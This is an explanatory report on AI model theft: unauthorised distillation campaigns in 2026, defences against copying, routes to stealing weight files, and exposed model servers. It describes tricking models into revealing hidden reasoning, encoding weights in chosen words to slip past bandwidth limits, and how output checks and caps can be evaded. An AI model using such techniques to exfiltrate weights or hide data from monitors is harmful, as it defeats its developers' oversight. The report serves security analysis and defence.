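More elaborate methods also have the student write answers and train it to prefer the teacher's, but they may not be worth the extra effort. Liu and colleagues gave six methods 1,000 queries each, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as teacher and an 8-billion-parameter one as student. Plain imitation averaged 61.1% on six standard tests, level with the best method, and two of the three elaborate methods did worse. However, plain imitation scored 60.7% with only 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. The benchmark doesn't include the student's score before training, and since the student was a finished chat model, it probably had most of this ability already. The results are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much a copier gains.

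### What the student picks up

Early work showed that even poor prompts can be enough to copy a model. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied image classifiers by sending them unrelated photographs and training a new model on the outputs. A reasonable copy of a commercial image service cost them as little as $30. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and colleagues copied text classifiers and question-answering systems with queries made of random words. Their copies started from BERT, a public model already trained on English text, so they only had to learn the task from the queries.

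A general chatbot has no single task for a copy to learn. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters judged small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to be nearly as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed little or no improvement on anything the training data did not cover well. The small models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, tidy style but not its knowledge. Facts transfer poorly because one fact rarely follows from another, so training a model on a thousand good answers about chemistry won't teach it the history of Mongolia.

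Reasoning transfers better, because the same steps help with many problems. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and this trace can run to thousands of tokens. The student can learn very little from a final answer alone, but the trace also shows how the teacher broke the problem up, where it checked its work and when it dropped a bad approach, and the student can learn each of these steps.

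In its 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model. The model trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The one trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions, solved 72.6%. This was authorised distillation, since DeepSeek owned R1. OpenAI ran a similar test with its own models, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post about distillation. Student models trained on full reasoning traces generally beat those trained on summaries and final answers on cybersecurity tests.

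This is why providers now show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and why copiers work so hard to get the original.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its safeguards do not carry over to a student model. The company's experiments also suggest that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. The first claim is plausible because a copier who keeps only useful answers will discard the teacher's refusals. But a copier could also keep the refusals or add safety training, so the student's safety depends largely on who trains it.

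### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign in which the senders used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini print its full reasoning traces. The range of questions suggested that they wanted to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces. It did not name the senders.

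Anthropic did name names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), also from February, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' traffic with that of ordinary customers. In June, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports, Anthropic added Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks. By September it was accusing seven companies:

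| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
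| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

An exchange is one request and its answer, and many exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude tidy up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its Kimi model's. It saved at least some of the answers for training. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from selected customers who used coding tools.

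Those customers did not know their data was going to an American company. The data included live passwords exposed by an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise and by a technician working on a Russian government database.

Other companies relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that log their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's, so Anthropic concluded that the reseller existed to harvest conversations.

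To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic in February cited internet addresses, details of requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and accounts it could trace to individual researchers at DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax's traffic fitted that company's product plans, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This is good evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, but outsiders can't inspect it. Anthropic also used the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy that it already supported and that would hold back its competitors.

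OpenAI has published less. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot for part of the campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. The link is plausible, though, because Anthropic had described a similar trick by Moonshot a few weeks earlier.

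### The government's advisory, and its dates

On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

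According to the agencies, companies training copies send some requests directly to the American AI companies, and others through cloud providers or through services that combine many models and strip out details about the user. They also use "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that hide where a request comes from. To save money, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and tests the answers for signs of tampering.

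All this fits Anthropic's account. The evidence about DeepSeek's models is much weaker. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek copied twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the twelve came out later:

| Models on the agencies' list | Public release |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
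| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024, if this means GPT-4o mini |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Nine of the twelve were not yet public when DeepSeek released R1. The last three came out after mid-2025, so they also fall outside the agencies' own period.

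There is a charitable reading. DeepSeek kept the names for later versions, with a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, and V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. If the agencies meant the whole series, most of the list becomes possible. But they also attack DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million as misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms and lists the US*, calls this the advisory's sharpest line. That figure is for the original V3, which can't have learned from Claude 3.7 or GPT-5. (DeepSeek's report on V3 had itself stated that the figure covered only the final training run, and left out earlier research and experiments.)

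MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. Moonshot's entry lists gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone use and build on them. These look like careless drafting, perhaps by someone merging lists from several companies. They make the advisory a poor source on how DeepSeek made the original R1 and V3, though Anthropic has better evidence that DeepSeek copied Claude.

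DeepSeek had already answered part of the charge. When *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, the researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' models. This answer covers only OpenAI and the original R1, not Claude or events in 2026. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the companies it accuses.

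### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

Distillation itself is generally accepted. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows anyone to distil it, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. The objections are to copying without permission, at scale and under false names.

Calling all of this "theft" lumps together several different acts. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards, or using stolen API keys, is fraud regardless of what the user does with the answers. Training a rival model on the answers is a breach of contract. OpenAI's terms, for example, give customers the rights to the output but forbid them to use it to develop competing models. But a company that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to those terms, in which case they don't bind it. Copyright probably doesn't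 help the provider much either, since the US Copyright Office holds that text generated entirely by a machine has no protection. The claim of theft is strongest for hidden reasoning, because the provider takes steps to keep it secret and the copier has to use deceptive prompts to get it.

American AI companies also face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This history weakens the argument that learning from someone else's text without permission is itself theft, though it doesn't excuse fake accounts or stolen cards.

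The accusers differ on how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Anthropic writes that their advances depend on it "in significant part". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more guarded in an April memo, writing that the copies do not fully match the originals but sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of them has put a number on it.

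The agencies speak of billions of copied tokens. DeepSeek trained the original V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, too few to supply a model's general knowledge. The later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and use tools, need far less data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times that number, which is enough to matter even if most of them were useless.

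So distillation could explain much of how well these models reason and write code, but the companies would still have needed their own engineers, chips and basic training. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published such a test.

Kratsios also argued that the copies' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the accused companies should fall further behind as providers tighten their defences. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry those companies much. An expert quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* says that beliefs like Kratsios's shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

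### Defences, and what they cost honest users

#### Spotting the copier

Providers can detect copying when hundreds of accounts send variations of the same prompt, with shared payment details and coordinated timing. A single prompt from a copier looks like any other. The agencies also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company.

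Providers act on such signs by closing accounts in bulk. 新智元 reports that OpenAI closes whole networks at once, thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, Alibaba sent almost 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy programmer with a coding agent can generate hundreds of requests a day, so a limit strict enough to stop Alibaba would also catch some of Anthropic's best customers.

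Liu and colleagues tested whether three detectors could recognise copying from the text of the prompts alone, using batches of 50 queries. Two of the detectors caught all 20 batches from the method that generates its own questions, because its templates and follow-ups look unusual. Against plain imitation, where the copier takes prompts from a mixed pool of real conversations and test questions, one detector caught none of the 20 batches and the other two caught one each.

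The same test shows little about false alarms, because it used only four batches of honest queries. Two of the detectors flagged none of them, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still flag none of the four about 6% of the time. The researchers set the thresholds so that roughly one honest batch in 20 would trigger an alarm. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 queries could expect one alarm. That might justify looking more closely at an account, but it would not justify closing it.

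#### Spoiling the answers

A provider can also keep answering a suspected copier but make the answers worse for training. US security agencies recommend this, and Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*, highlights its most awkward feature, that the provider would not tell the user. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google already has real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance.

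Liu and colleagues tested three published techniques. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the model towards words that should harm a student trained on them. DOGe retrains the model's last layer for the same purpose. Trace rewriting has a model reword the whole answer before the customer sees it. The teacher was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student had 7 billion parameters, and each copier had 1,000 queries. The students' average accuracy, in per cent, was:

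| How the copier trains the student | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain imitation | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| Imitation with generated questions | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

The largest drop was 3.5 points, and two of the nine students trained on defended outputs did slightly better than without the defence. The test put these techniques at a slight disadvantage because the teacher was not a reasoning model, and longer reasoning traces would have given them more to spoil. But a copier who trains on millions of exchanges can discard many of the spoiled ones, and the agencies believe that Chinese companies already check for them.

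The benchmark did not measure how much worse the altered answers were for honest customers. This matters because some honest customers will receive them. They may put subtly worse code into use without knowing it was altered, whereas a wrongly banned customer knows about the ban and can complain.

#### Marking the answers

Instead of preventing the copy, a provider can try to prove it afterwards. A student trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the watermark itself. Liu and colleagues tested three such marks, and none of them worked reliably. For one, known as Radioactivity, the test gives the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance:

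| How the copier trains the student | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Imitation with generated questions | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers | 0.03 | 0.18 |

In the middle row, a student model that had never seen a marked answer failed the test as badly as one that had. A company relying on the test would therefore have accused an innocent rival with what looked like near-certainty.

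A fourth method, which needs no mark, counts how often the suspect model gives the same answers as the teacher to 508 multiple-choice questions. All three real copies matched the teacher less often than two models that were not copies. Those two were finished chat models from the teacher's Qwen family, which may explain their high agreement, but similarity within a model family would also confuse a real investigation.

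Copiers can also reword the text before training to hide the mark. Translating marked answers into French and back moved Radioactivity's result closer to that of a student trained on unmarked text, though the mark was already too faint to prove anything. Translation also reduced the student's accuracy from 58% to 49%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only two points, but made the student's answers much less similar to the teacher's.

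#### Hiding the reasoning

The most direct defence is to withhold the model's full reasoning, which copiers want most. Claude and OpenAI's models return summaries instead, and copiers responded by tricking the models into revealing the full reasoning. Anthropic found one company testing over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then using the few that worked in a larger attack. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the model's reasoning, because copiers used such edits to make Claude reveal it. These defences also make things harder for honest users, who can't read the full reasoning to see where an answer went wrong. Developers with new accounts have less freedom to rearrange a long conversation.

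Ordinary safety filters can also hinder copying. Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up on Fable because its safeguards spoiled too many of the answers. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A provider's defences may send a copier to its competitors, which is one reason the agencies want companies to share what they see.

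Anthropic can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. This doesn't require guessing a user's purpose from their prompts, and it makes each replacement account more expensive. It does little to stop resellers who hold genuine accounts or stolen keys that belong to real companies.

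## Stealing the weight files

A thief who steals a model's weight files gets the original model and doesn't have to train a copy, as he would with distillation. RAND, a US research organisation, studied this kind of theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model, and he might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

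The defender's main advantage is the size of the weight files. A password fits in a text message, but RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes, and a thief has to send that much data over a network connection or carry it out on a storage device.

### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack routes, from exploiting out-of-date software to breaking in with weapons. Only five, including extraction and distillation, are specific to AI.

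**Storage and backups.** An AI company usually has several copies of its weights. Training produces a series of saved versions, researchers make copies for experiments, and the servers that answer customers need copies too. A thief needs only the least protected copy. A speaker in a FAR.AI talk on data-centre security said that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops, but expected this to become rarer. RAND advises companies to move every copy to a small number of monitored systems, because they can't control copies they have lost track of.

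Encrypting the stored files protects them if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder can use the decryption key. The intruder may get in through a computer far from the data centre. RAND gives the example of a break-in at the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

A server has to decrypt a model's weights into memory to use them. On an ordinary machine, an intruder with full control can copy them from there, even if the company encrypts its disks. Flaws in the model server can give an outsider this control. Other flaws expose less data. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that on some graphics chips one program could read data that another had left in a small working memory. On one AMD card, it recovered about 181 megabytes per chatbot query, which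 was enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answer but was not a copy of the model.

**Insiders.** An employee with access can skip most of the steps an outsider needs. RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired among the ways to reach the weights through people. Its experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about what to do. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests giving staff a narrow interface that lets them run or retrain the model but not obtain the weight file. This seems a good compromise, since few researchers need to read the weights directly.

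Some customers run a model on their own machines, for instance to keep their data private. The weights are then only as safe as the customer's network and staff.

**Physical access and side channels.** A visitor can steal weights without removing a server. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of the device it is plugged into. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures physical effects of the computer's work, such as its power use, radio emissions or timing. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions electromagnetic and timing attacks mainly as a threat to models running outside the data centre.

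The electromagnetic attack works because a chip's emissions depend slightly on the numbers it is multiplying. The attacker feeds in known inputs and records the emissions. For each weight, he guesses a value, predicts how the emissions should vary from input to input if the guess is right, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights this way from an Nvidia Jetson, a small board for robots and cameras. *TPUXtract* (2024) identified the layer settings of networks on a small Google chip with 99.91% accuracy, which reveals a network's architecture but not its weights.

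Doing this for a trillion weights, spread over many chips in a guarded building, looks hopeless. Tapping a cable is more worrying because it captures data in bulk. *Hermes Attack* (2021) recorded the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics card and rebuilt image-recognition models with no loss of accuracy, which was possible because the traffic was unencrypted. RAND's experts disagreed widely on how feasible side channels are, and feasibility probably does vary that widely between types.

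### Losses and near misses

The two best-documented losses of weights involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is small enough to download over a home internet connection. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

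In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking permanently. Mistral and Meta had both chosen to hand out their files, and Meta had given them to a large number of people.

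A partner who has only API access can do less lasting damage. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders were using Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong hacking skills, through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what was probably the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out.

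#### Two insiders

In the best-known prosecution of an AI insider, a federal jury convicted Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied text from hundreds of confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. The trade secrets in the case concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, rather than model weights.

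The case at OpenAI is at a much earlier stage. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on 30 September staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The company put a camera in the room, and according to the FBI it filmed an engineer coming in and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and he first appeared in court on 13 October. He is charged with intercepting conversations, not taking files, and the complaint doesn't say what he meant to do with the recordings.

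OpenAI said it had "no indications" at the time that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A company can't honestly say more than that early in an investigation, and how reliable the statement is depends on how much the company's systems record. RAND's national-security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The short list of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that there have been no others.

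#### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral, a months-old security startup, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. The agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack chat messages about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

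Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some customer contact and account details. It said that Cathedral never reached the weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. If so, the 12 hours measure how well Anthropic's suppliers protect their products, and are weak evidence about the defences around the weights.

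The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Chowdhary (2026) points out in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how hard the break-in was.

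Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the problem was real and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic's monitoring seems to have worked reasonably well. The company says it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day.

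Both October cases involved conversations about how to build models, and neither involved weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 study, explains why this kind of knowledge is harder to protect. Weights are a single digital object, whereas know-how is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A thief can sometimes get it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A recorder in a conference room can therefore be a good tool for stealing know-how, though it is poorly suited to stealing a terabyte of weights.

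### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its levels by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with a second factor, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security tests |
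| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

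In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national-security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the higher ones, with some thinking the SL3 measures would stop any attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder the top states. Nobody has published a test of the upper levels against a state, so they rest on informed opinion.

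RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent encryption can still have its weights stolen by an employee it hired carelessly.

AI companies don't publish which level they have reached, as the FAR.AI speaker noted, but they do publish targets. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework matched RAND levels to the dangerous abilities a model might acquire, starting at SL2 and rising to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, aimed mainly at skilled attackers without state backing. Its standard left out sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop, so it would fall somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. In 2026 RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels of a parallel scale for know-how.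 RAND appears to be guessing, and customers and governments are unlikely to know much more.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The time to send it out is

time = size / (compression × number of channels × speed of each channel)

At one gigabit per second, which is 125 megabytes per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A company that caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second stretches this to a million seconds, or 11.6 days, which gives its security staff a fair chance to notice. The thief can shorten the wait by shrinking the file or by using several channels at once:

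| Speed | Full terabyte | Compressed to half | Compressed to a sixteenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 minutes |
| One megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 17 hours |
| Ten channels, each at one megabyte per second | 1.2 days | 14 hours | 1.7 hours |

A thief can easily halve a file that uses one byte per weight by reducing it to four bits per weight. Many people already run models this way, with a modest loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compression of 16 to 100 times with little damage to the model. Such high compression is practical for a thief, who can accept a file that takes a long time to unpack, while ordinary compression has to leave the model fast enough to use. A file already at one byte per weight can't be compressed as much as one at two bytes, so the low end of that range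 is the safer assumption here.

The last row of the table shows why a limit on each connection isn't enough. The company has to cap the total across every route out of the machines that hold weights. If a thief could compress the weights 16-fold, that cap would have to be about 24 kilobytes per second for the theft to take 30 days.

### What the defences achieve

#### Limits on outgoing data

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would hardly bother legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful. Based on some arithmetic, each side seems to be right about a different part of the system.

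In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that its models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or about 133 billion tokens by RAND's rule of thumb. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits, so a day's answers could hold about 280 gigabytes. A thief who controlled the whole service could send out a terabyte in three and a half days without exceeding the normal volume of answers. A cap of 24 kilobytes per second would shut down a service of that size.

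By contrast, a single server that writes 5,000 tokens per second sends at most about 11 kilobytes of answers per second, so sending a terabyte would take three years. The company can therefore set a very tight limit on each server's outgoing data without customers noticing. The thief then has to capture many servers. With 100 of them, and without compression, he needs about 11 days to steal a terabyte.

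Limits on outgoing data work best close to the weights, on small groups of machines, and they work better for text services than for those that send out images or video. They also obstruct the company's own transfers of new models between data centres, which need a separate, well-guarded route. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. In 2025 Anthropic described its bandwidth controls as preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

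#### Checking that answers match the model

An intruder on a server with tight limits on outgoing data can still hide the weights in the model's answers. When several next words are reasonable, the intruder can choose one to encode a bit instead of leaving the choice to chance. For example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The text still looks normal, and an accomplice posing as a customer can read off the bits.

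The company can prevent most of this by fixing the random numbers in advance. A second machine, which the intruder doesn't control, repeats some of the calculations with the same random numbers and checks that the words match. They won't always match, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which sometimes changes the word chosen when two are almost equally likely. The second machine therefore has to accept mismatches that rounding could explain, and the intruder can hide data only in those.

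*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this check on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. The false-alarm rate was 0.01%, but a large service would still get many false alarms every day and would have to handle them automatically.

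For the thief with 100 servers, compression by a factor of 16 cuts the time needed from 11 days to 16 hours, and the check raises that to about four and a half months. This is a strong result for the defender, but it assumes that the thief can't also take over the checking machine. That machine also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs at least as much protection as the servers it checks.

#### Encrypted memory

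RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a program and its data in a sealed area that even the people who run the machine can't read. When the server starts, the chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded. A separate key service checks the signature and releases the key to the weights only if the software is approved. The server then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area.

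In mid-2024 RAND considered encrypted memory promising but not ready for production. Nvidia's H100 chip already supported it, and a benchmark that year measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries and close to zero for large models. The name is slightly misleading on the H100, because the chip protects its own memory by blocking access to it, not by encrypting its contents. The chip does encrypt its traffic with the main processor, which would defeat the tap in *Hermes Attack*.

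Cost is therefore a poor reason not to use confidential computing, but the protection has limits. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their statements, using a device that cost under $1,000 to build and was placed on a server's memory connection. The researchers could also use those keys to undermine Nvidia's system. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is presumably why RAND pairs confidential computing with more guards at SL4. Confidential computing also doesn't protect against flaws in the approved software. If the model server has a bug that lets outsiders run commands, they can run them inside the sealed area.

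#### Splitting access between people

The cheapest protection against insiders is to require two people to approve any direct access to the weights, a rule Anthropic included in its 2025 controls. Suppose that 50 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of deciding to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5%, but the chance that at least two do is about 0.1%, and those two would still have to find each other.

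Those probabilities are invented, and no company has published real ones. The calculation also assumes that the second person checks the request. An intruder who has taken over two employees' accounts can approve his own request, and colleagues do each other favours. In the Google case, prosecutors said another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China.

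## Attacks on model servers, gateways and agent platforms

Requiring two people to approve access to the weights doesn't stop an outsider who takes over the program that has already loaded them. Model servers, gateways and agent platforms are network software, and most of their flaws are familiar from web security. But an intruder who exploits one may gain control of a large number of graphics chips or obtain the keys to a company's accounts with every model provider it uses.

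### Servers with no login

Ollama, a popular program for running open models on a personal computer, treats anyone who can send it a request as the machine's owner, so it requires no password. This is reasonable by default, because Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on (Tenable, *CVE-2026-7482*, 2026). But an operator who wants to use the model from another machine may change one setting so that Ollama listens on every network connection. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then run the models, delete them or load new ones. Because the exposure comes from the operator's configuration and not from a bug in Ollama, the operator has to fix it by reversing the setting or putting a proxy with a login in front of the server.

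Many operators have done neither. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and reported in January 2026 that about 175,000 addresses in 130 countries had been running Ollama. About 23,000 of these made up most of the sightings. Many of the others appeared only briefly, as would be expected of home connections whose addresses change. Only about a fifth of the roughly 1,100 exposed Ollama servers that Cisco looked up in 2025 had a model ready to use.

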